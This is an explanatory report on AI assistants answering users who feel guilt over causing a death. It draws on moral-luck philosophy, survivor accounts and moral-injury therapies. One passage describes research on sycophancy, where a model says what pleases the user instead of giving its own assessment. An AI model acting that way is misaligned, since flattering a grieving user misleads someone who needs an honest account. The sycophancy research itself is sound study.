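# How AI assistants should respond when users disclose guilt over causing serious harm

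## Who makes these disclosures and what the main terms mean

AI assistants are chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them for personal problems as well as work. Some users write that they blame themselves for killing or injuring someone, failing to prevent a death, or surviving when others died. The assistant has to answer within seconds, knowing little beyond what the user has typed. It cannot check whether the user is at fault, and it may not be able to tell whether the user is safe.

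Nobody has counted how often users tell AI assistants they feel guilty about causing serious harm, but there are figures on the broader habit of turning to chatbots for comfort. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots and one in ten used them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, the share using them for emotional support was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). A RAND Corporation study found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026). Nearly two-thirds of those users had told no one about it (KPRC Click2Houston, *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults*, 2026). *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and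 colleagues, 2026) cites a higher figure for how many people turn to chatbots for emotional support, around 25%, and puts such support at roughly 3% of conversations with general-purpose models. These estimates come from different surveys, so the gap between 10% and 25% is not evidence of growth.

Social psychologist Maryann Gray estimates in VICE's *After a Person Accidentally Kills Someone* that around 30,000 people a year in the United States kill someone by accident. Gray killed a child in a road accident in 1977 and later founded Accidental Impacts, a support group for people in her position. If one in ten of those 30,000 people used a chatbot for support, as other adults do, there would be about 3,000 new users a year, in addition to people still troubled by a death they caused decades ago. Gray's earlier estimate was 20,000, so this calculation gives only an order of magnitude for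 the gravest disclosures.

### Five example users

Five invented users stand for the range of people who might write such a message.

- A sober driver, within the speed limit, hit a child who ran into the road. The child died.
- A parent saw that a child was feverish in the evening and waited until morning before going to hospital. The child died.
- A driver who had been drinking crashed the car and killed a friend.
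- A passenger survived the sinking of a boat. Others on board did not.
- A person feels certain of having hit someone with the car last night. Nothing supports this, and the person keeps asking the assistant whether it happened.

The sober driver resembles the one in Bernard Williams's well-known philosophical example, retold in *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war*, who kills a child who suddenly darts into the street. That driver feels agent-regret, the regret of having caused a harm oneself, which can be fitting even without fault. The driver who had been drinking resembles Kate, whose therapy is described in *Moving forward with the loss of a loved one*. Kate was tired and over the alcohol limit when she drove her friends home after a night out celebrating their exam results. She hit a lamppost, and her best friend died on impact. She came to therapy believing that she was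 100% responsible and "a pathetic person".

All five could begin by saying that someone is dead because of them. A reply based only on that statement would suit some of them badly, because the drinking driver did something wrong, the sober driver did not, and in the last case there may be no victim.

### Guilt, shame, moral injury and survivor's guilt

Guilt is distress about something one did or failed to do, combined with the belief that it was wrong, whereas shame is distress about what one is. *The role of guilt in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* similarly defines guilt as a negative judgement of a specific act and shame as a more stable judgement of the whole self. The parent who thinks "I should have gone in that night" feels guilt. If the thought becomes "I am not fit to be a parent", the guilt has turned into shame. Many people feel both, as Kate does when one of her two beliefs about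 herself expresses guilt and the other expresses shame.

The same article lists four beliefs that often contribute to guilt after trauma. People think they broke their own standards of right and wrong, were responsible and could have prevented the event, had no good justification for what they did, and knew more beforehand than they really did. The last is hindsight bias, which means judging a past choice as if one had known then what one learned later. The parent is especially prone to it, because a fever that looked ordinary at nine in the evening looks like a warning once the child has died.

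Moral injury has two standard definitions, which cover different people. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay introduced the term after treating Vietnam veterans. Knowable Magazine quotes his definition as a "betrayal of what's right, by someone who holds legitimate authority" when the stakes are high. His 1994 book *Achilles in Vietnam* describes a soldier whose platoon fired on people at a beach because commanders had said the people were unloading weapons. In daylight, the soldiers saw that they had killed fishermen and children.

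In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues widened the idea. *Moral Injury in Elite Sport* summarises their version as the lasting psychological, social or spiritual harm that can follow when people commit, fail to prevent, witness or learn about acts that violate their deeply held moral beliefs. This version doesn't require betrayal by a commander, so both drivers and the parent could suffer moral injury in this sense. The boat survivor could also suffer it in Shay's sense if the operator had knowingly put out in an unsafe vessel. Both kinds can also arise from one event. *Cognitive therapy for moral injury in post-traumatic stress disorder* describes Tania, a junior doctor who was covering two wards on a night shift when a young patient died. She blamed herself because she believed she had missed signs that the patient was deteriorating. She also felt betrayed by the hospital, whose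 on-call consultant had been slow to come and which offered her no support afterwards.

Moral injury is not a mental disorder, though the current American diagnostic manual has a code for a "Moral, Religious or Spiritual Problem", as *Moral Injury and Post‐Traumatic Stress Disorder in War* notes. Moral injury often accompanies post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which centres on fear. How far the term should apply beyond soldiers is unsettled. *Moral Injury*, a 2024 fact sheet from the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies, includes a driver who kills a pedestrian among its examples. Jason Nieuwsma, a psychologist at Duke University, told Knowable Magazine that he and other researchers had hesitated to apply the term to civilians because they feared diluting it. Litz told the same magazine that the prevalence of moral injury was "utterly unknown" because there was no good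 measure, which is a reason to be careful with figures such as the 12% to 18% of returning US troops given in *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war*.

Survivor's guilt is guilt at having lived when others died, whether or not the survivor believes they contributed to the deaths. People can have it without having PTSD, according to *Enhancing your delivery of cognitive therapy for PTSD*. In ordinary speech, people use the term more loosely. One person interviewed in Marie Claire's *Accidental Killers* (2023) used it for the feeling of having accidentally caused a death. An assistant therefore can't tell what happened just from a user's mention of "survivor's guilt".

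### What people who caused a death report

Gray's account is among the fullest. She was 22 and driving on a rural highway in Ohio when an eight-year-old boy named Brian ran out in front of her car. The police classed it as a "dart-out" and she faced no charge. She did not drive for about two years, and she had flashbacks and intrusive images for much longer. She never had children because she did not trust herself to raise one. After moving to California, she stopped mentioning the accident to anyone, though she thought about it all the time. She described her reasoning to Allis in *How Do you Move Forward After Causing Accidental Death Or Injury?*: "What right do I have to ask for sympathy?" Her parents, friends, professors and even a therapist had told her that it was not her fault and that she should move on. She tried, and the symptoms "went underground".

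She stayed silent until 2003, when an elderly driver killed ten people at a market in Santa Monica and she wrote a radio commentary about her own accident. She had expected condemnation but received mostly support.

Other accounts have much in common with hers. Pia Andreatta, a psychologist at the University of Innsbruck, interviewed 25 people who had unintentionally caused a death or a severe injury. Her summary in *Oral and Posters, June 8* (2013), the abstracts of a European trauma conference, lists post-traumatic reactions, suicidal thoughts, several kinds of guilt, and an expectation that "life" itself would punish them. Some interviewees defended themselves by disparaging the victim. Taking responsibility helped some accept what had happened, but others who took responsibility never got past the event. Andreatta (2015), in *Ohne Absicht schuldig* ("Guilty without intent"), describes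 a professional driver who closely resembles the sober driver in the examples. She had obeyed every traffic rule and killed a child. Although she was legally innocent, the guilt still weighed on her years later, and she told Andreatta that nothing had been the same since.

The wish to be punished recurs in these accounts. David Peters was 19 when he misjudged a bend with the sun in his eyes and killed a woman riding on the back of a motorcycle. He told Knowable Magazine that at times he wished he were dead, and that years later he bought a motorcycle, thinking it would be "sort of justice" to die on one. A grief counsellor quoted in Marie Claire has seen an intense urge to do penance in people soon after their accident. According to the ISTSS fact sheet, people with moral injury may not seek help because they do not believe they deserve to feel better.

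The body of evidence is small. Rassool and Nel (2012), in *Experiences of causing an accidental death*, called research from the perspective of those who have accidentally caused a death "extremely sparse", and their own study used interviews with five drivers who answered an online advertisement. Gray told Allis that hers were the only research articles. That overlooks the work of Andreatta and of Rassool and Nel, but including it adds only thirty interviews. Research on medical staff helps a little. *Secondary Traumatic Stress and Moral Injury in Maternity Care Providers* cites a study of three practitioners who felt morally responsible for an infant's death that was not their fault.

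Nearly all of these people also chose to talk to researchers. Someone who recovered quickly has little reason to answer a study's advertisement, and someone who has told nobody may never see it. The studies therefore show that lasting guilt, withdrawal and suicidal thoughts occur after accidental killing, but not how common they are, so an assistant has no basis for quoting odds to a user.

### Whether people tell machines more

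People who feel they don't deserve sympathy and expect to be hated have an obvious reason to try talking to an AI assistant, which cannot hate anyone. The evidence broadly fits this, though none of it is about people who caused a death.

Shi and colleagues asked participants to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month, good or bad, and choose whether to share it with an AI chatbot or a stranger. In three samples, 75.5%, 69.6% and 63.2% chose the AI. Participants expected more emotional support from a human but also more judgement, and the difference in expected judgement was larger. But in a separate 28-day study, whose question did not specify a stranger, more people initially preferred a human for personal matters.

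Participants who talked to a human for five minutes rated that listener as much less judgemental than they had expected. The listeners had been told to be supportive, so this doesn't show how a neighbour would react, but it suggests that people overestimate how harshly a sympathetic listener will judge them, much as Gray did before 2003. The first conversation also influenced whom participants would choose next. Of those assigned to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a person. If a user has told no one else what they did, a good conversation with a chatbot could make them less likely to talk to a person.

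The evidence on shame in particular is thinner. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a paper on conversational interfaces, cites a study in which people disclosed shame more readily to a disembodied voice agent than to a human interviewer or an agent with a body. It also notes that studies conflict on whether people hold back more when a machine seems more human. Interview studies also suggest that some people confide more readily in a machine. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) reports that several people with mental health disorders were more willing to disclose sensitive thoughts to a language model than to a clinician. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), users of companion bots said they confided in a bot because it does not know their friends and cannot gossip. Participants using an AI diary in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026)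 said they had shared things they would not normally tell other people, including the death of a relative. These are small groups describing their own behaviour, and people who already use a chatbot are likely to think well of confiding in one. Some users will probably tell an assistant about a death before they tell anyone else, but nobody knows what share.

### What the evidence can support

Most of what researchers know about helping such people comes from courses of therapy led by trained clinicians. Tania's therapist assessed her symptoms before treating her. Kate's therapist could gently question her beliefs and watch how she reacted. An assistant may get one message from an anonymous user and never hear from that person again. A technique that works in the eighth session of therapy may have no effect or do harm as a paragraph of text, and researchers cannot tell which from the therapy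 literature.

No published trial appears to have tested an assistant's replies to people who disclose guilt over a death. The closest studies each cover only part of the problem. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) deals with sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user instead of giving its own assessment. It grades replies on whether they assign the user any blame in a conflict with someone else, counting even partial or conditional blame and ignoring tone. People describing a quarrel usually hope to hear that they weren't at fault, but a sober driver who has killed someone may already blame themselves, so it is hard to say which answer would count as pleasing.

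*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes test prompts that come closer to the feeling of these disclosures. The imagined users think they deserve to suffer, and one complains that "saying sorry feels too easy", but their offences are things like a broken promise or a mistake at work.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026) offers a scale that could apply directly to self-blame. It scores, from 1 to 4, how strongly a reply endorses a user's judgement that someone did wrong, including when that person is the user. A plain statement that the conduct was wrong scores 2, and an attack on someone's character scores 4. But if both drivers say they did wrong and the assistant tells each of them, "What you did was wrong," both replies score 2, even though the first driver was sober and the second had been drinking.

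## From causing harm to being at fault

People who blame themselves often go from "I caused a death" to "I deserve to suffer" in one sentence, but the full reasoning usually has six steps.

1. I caused it.
2. I could have prevented it.
3. I should have known.
4. So I did wrong.
5. So I am a bad person.
6. So I deserve to suffer.

Kate, who killed her best friend while driving over the alcohol limit, believed that she was entirely responsible and that she was pathetic. She went straight from step 1 to step 5. The middle steps matter because the argument fails at different steps for different people, and for some, several of the steps hold.

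The psychologist Edward Kubany, who worked with combat veterans and battered women, developed a widely used model of guilt after trauma. He defined guilt as distress combined with the four kinds of belief already described. Responsibility corresponds to step 1, foreseeability and preventability to steps 2 and 3, and wrongdoing to step 4. The belief that one lacked a good reason has no step of its own, because people who accuse themselves tend to leave out their reasons. The parent who waited until morning probably had some. Earlier fevers had passed overnight, the child was finally asleep, and hours in a waiting room are hard on a sick child.

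Kubany's four beliefs don't cover step 5, which is shame, or step 6, which is a claim about punishment. The model also doesn't establish whether a belief is true, and all four may be true in the case of the driver who had been drinking.

### What the person caused and could have prevented

Step 1 is true for both drivers, since each was driving the car that killed someone. It is less clear for the parent, who did not cause the illness. Waiting contributed to the death only if treatment that evening would have worked, which the parent may not know, though the hospital's doctors might. The boat survivor caused no harm merely by surviving. For the person who feels certain of having hit someone last night, there is no known collision, so nothing supports step 1. Debating whether that user drove carefully would concede that a collision happened.

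A person can also cause a death without being its only cause. The child ran into the road, and parked cars may have hidden the child until the last second. Therapists treating moral injury sometimes ask patients to divide responsibility among all such contributors in a pie chart.

Step 2 is true of almost everyone, so it proves very little. The sober driver could have saved the child by staying at home, stopping for petrol or taking another road, but he had no reason to do any of these. Bernard Williams's essay *Moral Luck* (reproduced on the website Information Philosopher) describes a driver in this position as wishing for a change that was in his power, had he only known it. If he could have prevented the death only by knowing something he had no way to know, he has reason to feel regret but not to blame himself.

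### What the parent could have known

Step 3 is where hindsight bias does most damage, and a calculation shows how. The numbers here are invented. Take 100,000 nights on which a child has a fever. Suppose that:

- a certain warning sign, perhaps unusual drowsiness, appears on 10% of those nights, which is 10,000 nights;
- disaster follows on 1 fever night in 10,000, which is 10 nights;
- the sign precedes 90% of disasters, which is 9 of the 10.

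So 9 of the 10,000 nights with the sign end in disaster. As a formula:

P(disaster | sign) = P(sign | disaster) × P(disaster) / P(sign) = 0.9 × 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.0009

That is a risk of about 1 in 1,100. On the other 9,991 nights with the sign, there is no disaster.

At nine that evening, the chance of a disaster given the sign was 0.09%, and that was the probability that mattered then. After the death, the sign seems to the parent to have been an obvious warning, because it was there that night and it comes before 90% of disasters. But that 90% doesn't measure how likely a disaster was once the sign appeared.

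This doesn't automatically clear the parent. The sign still made disaster nine times as likely as on an average fever night, and a parent who knew that might well have phoned for advice, since calling takes little effort. The risk also depends heavily on how common the sign is. If it appeared on only 0.1% of fever nights and the other figures stayed the same, 9% of nights with the sign would end in disaster. If a doctor had also told the parent to come in at once on seeing it, waiting would be hard to defend. "You are judging with hindsight" can therefore be false, depending on what the parent knew that evening.

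In *Beyond Self-Blame*, Pelacho-Rios, Ruiz-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 mothers and five fathers in Valencia province, Spain, whose children had died, and found much of this backward reasoning. Parents whose children had died suddenly, in ways that seemed preventable, described immediate and overwhelming guilt. They kept imagining the day with one thing changed. A mother whose daughter died in a traffic accident kept thinking about having let her go. Another wondered for more than two years whether taking her son to a dermatologist had contributed to his death.

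After a long illness, parents more often asked whether they had cared for the child well enough, by noticing symptoms early or relieving pain. Others asked whether they had been good parents at all, another form of step 5. A few felt no guilt. One mother said she could not have prevented her adult daughter's accident and was at peace with how she had raised her.

The link between "what if" thinking and cause of death is looser than this summary suggests. The researchers use the same mother, whose daughter died of heart disease, to illustrate both guilt after sudden death ("what if we had called the doctor earlier?") and guilt after long illness (her helplessness at her daughter's struggle to breathe). They also say they did not design the sample to compare causes of death. They left out anyone they judged to be in acute grief, and the deaths had happened nearly six years earlier on average.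 The interviews are weak evidence of which deaths produce "what if" thinking, though they are good evidence of what it is like.

They also include a clear case of someone stopping partway through the argument. One mother had bought the thing that poisoned her daughter, so she played a causal part, and not buying it would have prevented the poisoning. She blamed herself for a long time but eventually concluded that it was not her fault.

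### Degrees of fault

Step 4 holds only if the person fell short of the care they owed. Law and ordinary morality both recognise degrees of fault, which differ greatly.

| Degree | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faultless accident | The person took proper care and harm followed anyway | A sober, attentive driver hits a child who runs out |
| Reasonable error | The choice turned out badly, but a careful person could have made it on the same information | A parent waits out a fever that looks like all the earlier ones |
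| Negligence | The person failed to take care that a reasonable person would have taken | A driver keeps putting off a brake check |
| Recklessness | The person knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | A driver knows they have drunk too much and drives |
| Intention | The person meant to cause the harm | Someone shoots to kill |

None of the five users meant to hurt anyone. The parent's case could be reasonable error or negligence, depending on what they saw and what anyone had told them. The drinking driver was reckless if they knew they were unfit to drive. Someone who drives the morning after a party, wrongly believing the alcohol has worn off, is closer to negligence. Even the sober driver's place in the table isn't certain, because they could have been looking at a phone while driving within the speed limit.

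A bad outcome distorts judgements of fault. Wolf (2001) points out in *The Moral of Moral Luck* that it is often hard to tell how careless an act was, so people tend to suspect carelessness when damage is done. A doctor who misses a rare disease looks negligent if the patient falls into a coma, though few people would have asked about negligence if the patient had recovered. People who have caused a death can make the same inference about themselves, concluding that they must have done something bad because the outcome was so bad.

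### Whether a worse outcome means more blame

The drinking driver may know people who drove home just as drunk that night and killed nobody. In *Moral Luck*, a reply to Williams's essay of the same name, Thomas Nagel asks why the driver who kills should be more to blame when the only difference is that a pedestrian was there. Williams coined the term "moral luck", and Nagel uses it for cases where people judge someone morally for something that depends partly on factors outside that person's control.

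Nagel thinks that people do judge this way and that the judgment is more than a passing emotion. He imagines someone who has carelessly left a baby in a running bath and is rushing upstairs. They already know that if the baby has drowned they have done something awful, and that if not they have merely been careless. Nagel suggests that in such cases overall culpability looks like the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. Yet he is also drawn to the opposite principle, that nobody is to blame for what they can't control, and he concludes that the problem may have no solution.

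Nagel's rough formula multiplies fault by the seriousness of the outcome, so a sober driver who is not at fault bears no blame, however terrible the outcome. Nagel accepts this, saying that the driver will feel terrible but has no cause to reproach himself. The death adds to his blame only if he was at least slightly negligent, for example by not checking his brakes.

Wolf disagrees with him about the blame and gives a better account of the feeling. She imagines two truck drivers who have both neglected their brakes, raising the risk of an accident by ten percent. One kills a child. He has nightmares, can't drive for weeks and wants to do something for the family. The other reads about the accident in the paper, gets his brakes fixed and drives on untroubled. Wolf thinks they deserve equal blame because they were equally careless. But if the man who killed the child reacted as calmly as the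 other, people would be appalled, even if he admitted his negligence and correctly observed that thousands of drivers are just as careless every day. The drinking driver could truthfully say the same of other drunk drivers, but it would not be an excuse.

According to Wolf, the calm man lacks a virtue without a name, a readiness to take more responsibility for the results of one's actions than a bystander would assign. It leads people to offer to pay for a vase they broke even when it isn't clear they were at fault. Like any virtue, it can go too far, and she thinks friends are right to soothe the driver and stress how large a part luck played.

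### From a wrong act to a bad person who deserves to suffer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* separates judgements about whether an act was wrong from judgements about a person's character and about how much blame they deserve. Step 5 jumps from one kind of judgement to another. A single wrong act is limited evidence about someone's character, and the resulting death adds nothing to that evidence. The blog post *moral luck vice and culpability* (2009) illustrates this with two equally drunk drivers, one of whom kills a pedestrian while the other narrowly avoids an accident. The driver who killed has more to answer for because he is responsible for a death, but the two are equally bad people.

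A drunk driver who killed a friend can truthfully say, "I did something seriously wrong, and my friend died because of it." It doesn't follow that the driver is a worse person than those who drank as much, drove, and got home safely. A habit of drunk driving would be stronger evidence about the driver's character than that one night is.

Step 6 is weaker. Some philosophers hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and the example doesn't settle whether they are right. But even someone who agrees with them needs to know how much suffering is deserved, and Wolf finds no principle that matches a degree of blameworthiness to a proper amount of pain, punishment or guilt. Without one, self-punishment has no stopping point. In *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, David Sussman (2014) more usefully describes remorse as accepting an obligation to apologise to the people one has wronged, offer them recompense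 and perhaps submit to punishment. Years of private suffering do none of these things for the dead friend's family.

### The lorry driver who did nothing wrong

For the sober driver, the argument fails at step 3. There was nothing the driver should have known, so it doesn't follow that the driver did wrong, has a bad character or deserves to suffer. Williams used such a driver to ask what remains when someone causes harm without being at fault.

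Anyone who hears about the death can regret it, in the sense of wishing it had not happened, but a person can feel agent-regret only about what they themselves did or took part in. Williams observes that the lorry driver will feel differently even from a passenger in the cab, unless the passenger starts to think that he too might have prevented the death. The driver may also want to make some kind of restitution. To test whether someone's wish to compensate comes from agent-regret, Williams asks whether they would feel just as settled if somebody else arranged for the victim to receive an insurance payment. They probably would if the harm were a dented car. When a child has died, no payment would be enough, and the driver may still feel that he himself should do something, even when nothing can be done.

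Williams thinks people are right to try to comfort the driver and move him towards the position of a spectator, but that they would have doubts about a driver who got there too easily. He accepts that such regret can turn irrational and self-punishing, but says it would be "a kind of insanity" never to feel it.

A faultless driver who feels nothing special after a fatal crash is arguably missing something. MacKenzie, in *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck*, gives the example of a visitor to a Cambridge museum who tripped on his shoelace and smashed some Qing vases. People would tell him not to reproach himself, but they would think less of him if he didn't. The same is true, far more strongly, when a child has died. This argument rests on intuition, though, and intuitions about an imagined driver transfer poorly to a real one. A person who reports feeling nothing a day after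 a fatal crash may be in shock. The claim that something is missing is most convincing when someone has had time to take in what happened and still regards the death as having no more to do with them than a story in the news.

The argument for the opposite claim, that agent-regret is irrational, is that the driver and the passenger believe the same things about the accident, including that nobody was at fault. If the passenger has no reason for self-reproach, the driver seems to have none either.

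Sussman first tries to explain the regret without calling it rational. Drivers tend to be biased in their own favour, so a decent driver will not trust his own judgment that he was blameless. It is also worse to withhold an apology one owes, which is an injustice, than to offer one that nobody is owed, which is usually a kindness. On this account, the regret is a sensible precaution that should fade once people better placed to judge have cleared him. The account doesn't cover every case. MacKenzie imagines serving clam chowder to a guest with an allergy that nobody knew about, who ends up in hospital for a week. The cook has no doubt about her innocence but would still want to apologise.

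In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, David Enoch (2011) answers the argument by separating being responsible from taking responsibility. The driver is not responsible for the uncontrolled results of careful driving. But those results are close enough to his agency that he can take responsibility for them, as a parent may for what a young child does, and he may have a moral duty to do so. Nobody can do the same for Thomas Jefferson's slave-owning, which is too remote. This explains the difference between driver and passenger without blaming anyone. Sussman objects that it leaves out the driver's experience of feeling something close to self-blame, not just a call to apologise.

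Sussman's own solution starts from the idea that the innocent driver was briefly a threat to the child, who would have been entitled to stop him by force, even by firing a rocket launcher at the truck if she had had one. The accident therefore put the driver and the family on opposite sides, though neither had done wrong, and both need some way to acknowledge that this opposition is over. No ritual exists for that exact purpose, so people borrow apology. The driver asks for forgiveness, and the parents tell him there is nothing to forgive. If they never do, he may in time come to exonerate himself.

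Sussman's account is a strained way to describe a crash that lasted two seconds, but it explains why it matters who gives the answer. It also explains why agent-regret attaches more readily to acts than to omissions, which Sussman says Wolf leaves unexplained. On his account, a failure to act calls for agent-regret only when someone would have been entitled to force the person to act. The parent seems to meet this condition, since a neighbour who had known how ill the child was could rightly have taken the child to hospital over the parent's objections. The boat survivor usually would not meet it, so guilt at having lived needs a different explanation.

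MacKenzie thinks it is a mistake to demand proof that agent-regret is rational. She compares it with the embarrassment of a guest who arrives at a black-tie wedding in a ripped band T-shirt because an airline lost his suitcase. He apologises, and the couple tell him he doesn't need to. Both reactions are correct etiquette, although the guest did nothing wrong. In her view, the driver's regret and other people's reassurance are likewise parts of a single unwritten practice for getting through bad luck. One can still ask whether the practice is worth having. She suggests that it helps grieving parents by giving them someone to be angry with, though this is hard on the driver.

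None of these philosophers thinks the faultless driver is to blame, but Williams, Wolf and Enoch all expect an appropriate feeling to remain even so. "You were not at fault" can therefore be true without addressing that feeling. It contradicts step 4, which steps 5 and 6 depend on, but not step 1, which is true. Many people told Maryann Gray that she was not at fault, and it did not free her from the accident. On Sussman's account, they were also the wrong people to say it, because the family's answer was the one that counted. An assistant is in no better position, and it has only the driver's version of events, which limits what it can honestly say about fault.

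The mother who had let her daughter go told Pelacho-Rios and colleagues that she knew rationally that she could not have prevented the accident, but that "emotionally, the guilt still comes back." She may only half believe that she could not have prevented it, in which case going back over what she knew that day might help. Or she may believe it fully and still feel sorrow at her own part in what happened, which no evidence about fault would remove. In the interviews, the word "guilt" covers both. A user who writes "everyone tells me it wasn't my fault" has already heard the standard answer, and may also mean either one.

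## How moral injury is treated

A therapist can spend weeks finding out which of these a patient means, and some patients turn out to have a third kind of guilt, because they did do wrong. Treatments for moral injury have to work for all three kinds, but the people who design them disagree about how to treat patients who are right to blame themselves.

The US Veterans Health Administration endorses two therapies for PTSD. In prolonged exposure, patients go over the memory of a traumatic event repeatedly until it frightens them less. In cognitive processing therapy, they examine the beliefs they have drawn from the event. *Treatment for Moral Injury* (Burkman, Gloria and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis in which 60% to 72% of combat veterans still had PTSD after such treatment. Guilt may be part of the reason. Fear tends to fade when someone revisits a memory and nothing bad happens,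 but guilt over a death may remain because revisiting the memory doesn't change the fact that the person died.

*Moral injury prevention and intervention* (Williamson, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) reviews the newer treatments and finds no gold standard. It also reports concerns that prolonged exposure therapy can make guilt and shame worse. Most of the evidence comes from case studies and small trials, mainly with men who served in the military.

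### The dispute over accurate guilt

Cognitive therapists look for the beliefs that keep distress going and test them against the evidence. In 2009 Litz and colleagues objected that this approach assumes the beliefs are distorted, when a patient who thinks they did something terrible may be correct.

Hannah Murray and Anke Ehlers, psychologists at Oxford, write in *Cognitive therapy for moral injury in post-traumatic stress disorder* that they change only excessive beliefs. They would leave "I've taken someone's life" alone because it may be accurate, but they would question the belief that nobody will ever forgive or love the patient again. When a patient really is responsible, they help the patient work towards accepting it.

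In *A Controlled Trial of Adaptive Disclosure–Enhanced to Improve Functioning*, Litz, Yeterian and colleagues (2024) still object to cognitive approaches, which they describe as "yes–but". In their account, the therapist acknowledges what the patient did, then asks questions that play down the patient's responsibility, for instance by pointing to the confusion of combat. Their own therapy, Adaptive Disclosure, is meant to be "yes–and". The patient has time to describe what happened and receive compassion, then plans with the therapist how to repair what can be repaired.

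Both sides accept that some guilt is accurate and encourage amends, but they differ over what comes first. Murray and Ehlers start by looking for distortion, because they find that patients often overestimate their share of responsibility. That is a reasonable place to start with the sober driver or the parent, but it could go badly with the drinking driver. An hour of questions about the dark road and the late night may sound like an attempt to excuse the driver, even if the therapist plans to get to acceptance in a later session.

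Impact of Killing, a therapy that Shira Maguen and colleagues developed for veterans, combines challenging beliefs with acceptance. In the third and fourth sessions, therapists challenge some of the veteran's beliefs and set others aside. From the fifth session, they stop challenging beliefs and turn to acceptance, self-forgiveness and amends. Burkman and colleagues add that, as details emerge, a belief that seemed open to challenge may turn out to need acceptance. Because the therapist sees the veteran again the next week, they can adjust their approach.

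One trial of marines and sailors has compared the two approaches directly, with twelve hours of therapy in each. Litz and colleagues report that eight 90-minute sessions of Adaptive Disclosure did no worse than twelve 60-minute sessions of cognitive processing therapy on PTSD, depression and daily functioning. This is some evidence against the view that cognitive therapy is generally wrong for moral injury, but it doesn't settle the dispute, which is about patients whose guilt is accurate. Williamson and colleagues note that few studies record whether a patient did the harm, failed to prevent it or was betrayed by someone else. They still think therapy aimed at correcting beliefs may not suit people whose self-blame is justified.

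### Normalising and context

Murray and Ehlers begin by normalising, which means showing patients that other people react as they did. For example, someone who felt nothing at the scene may have decided that only a monster would react that way, so the therapist explains that numbness is a common automatic reaction. People who hide what happened rarely hear this.

Patients may also read first-person accounts, such as Atul Gawande's book on medical errors or the stories on the website of Accidental Impacts, a group founded by Maryann Gray. The therapist then asks what they think of the person in the account, whether that person deserves punishment, and if so, what kind. Patients are often kinder to that person than to themselves, and they can work on this difference in therapy.

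Therapists using Impact of Killing do something similar with a questionnaire. It lists thoughts that veterans of different wars have had about killing, including "I deserve to suffer for killing." The veteran marks the ones that fit while the therapist stays close by. Veterans told the researchers they found it hard to raise the subject themselves, and the list shows them that others have had the same thoughts.

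What these methods normalise is the reaction. Telling the drinking driver that plenty of people drive home drunk would normalise the act instead.

Next, the therapist helps the patient consider the circumstances in which the act took place. Murray and Ehlers describe a former child soldier who had killed another boy as part of his induction into a rebel army. His therapist asked him to picture the scene from above, as an impartial observer would see it. He saw that he too had been a terrified child and that his own life had been under threat. The exercise is not meant to persuade patients who bore some responsibility that they bore none.

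The parent's circumstances include what they knew that evening, which could count for or against them. The drinking driver's circumstances, such as tiredness or a celebration, help explain the choice to drive but don't excuse it.

### Tania and the responsibility pie chart

In the responsibility pie chart exercise, the patient lists every person and circumstance that contributed to the death and gives each a percentage based on how much it contributed. The patient's own slice comes last, because someone who starts by taking 100% has nothing left to assign to anyone else.

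Tania, the junior doctor whose patient died during her night shift, began at 100%. The patient, whom Murray and Ehlers call Queenie, had developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and Tania believed she had missed the signs. Tania had avoided reading the official report into the death, but in one session she and her therapist read it together.

The criticism of her in the report was milder than she had feared. The report found that the day shift had also missed signs of sepsis. Tania should have acted sooner on a worrying blood test, but Queenie was so ill that she would probably have died anyway. Tania and her therapist added these points to the chart, along with the pressures of the night, and her estimate of her own share of the responsibility fell to 20%.

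The published case gives only that last figure. A full chart might have looked like this, with every slice except Tania's invented:

| Contributor | Slice |
|---|---|
| How ill Queenie already was | 40% |
| The day shift, which missed signs of sepsis | 20% |
| The staffing that left Tania covering two wards | 15% |
| The consultant's slow arrival | 5% |
| Tania's delay in acting on the blood test | 20% |

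The chart's weakness is that it mixes cause with blame. An illness can cause a death but can't be blamed for it. If the illness is removed, Tania's share rises from 20% to a third (20 of the remaining 60 points), even though her conduct hasn't changed. Blame also doesn't have to add up to 100%, since two people who rob a shop together aren't each half guilty.

This matters most for the drinking driver. Their chart could include the unlit road, the bar and the friend who chose to get into the car. Each may have contributed to the death, but none makes the decision to drive less reckless. Giving the friend a share is also uncomfortable because some of the people Andreatta interviewed defended themselves by disparaging the victim. Lowering the driver's share from 100% to 60% might describe the causes fairly without reducing the driver's fault.

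The report probably helped Tania more than the arithmetic did. It gave her new facts, especially that Queenie would probably have died anyway, from people who had examined the case. They had also criticised her, which made their other findings easier to believe. If they had concluded that prompt treatment would have saved Queenie, Tania's slice of an accurate chart would have been larger.

### Judging the act and judging the person

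Tania still found 20% "unacceptable". She believed that doctors must be faultless because their mistakes can kill. Evidence about one night could not refute that belief, so her therapist addressed the belief directly.

For homework, Tania read a junior doctor's memoir and looked for imperfections in his behaviour. She then posted an anonymous survey in a Facebook group for junior doctors, asking about their mistakes, patients' deaths and failed exams. Most respondents admitted to making mistakes and feeling incompetent. Her belief that a good doctor has to be perfect fell from 100% to 50%.

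Many patients conclude that they are bad people because they did something wrong, as Kate did when she called herself pathetic. To question this conclusion, therapists draw attention to everything else the patient has done and cares about, or ask where the patient would stand on a line from wholly bad to wholly good. Murray and Ehlers say it is sometimes worth adding that a truly evil person would be unlikely to feel remorse. That is a fair point about the patient's character now, though it doesn't make the act any better.

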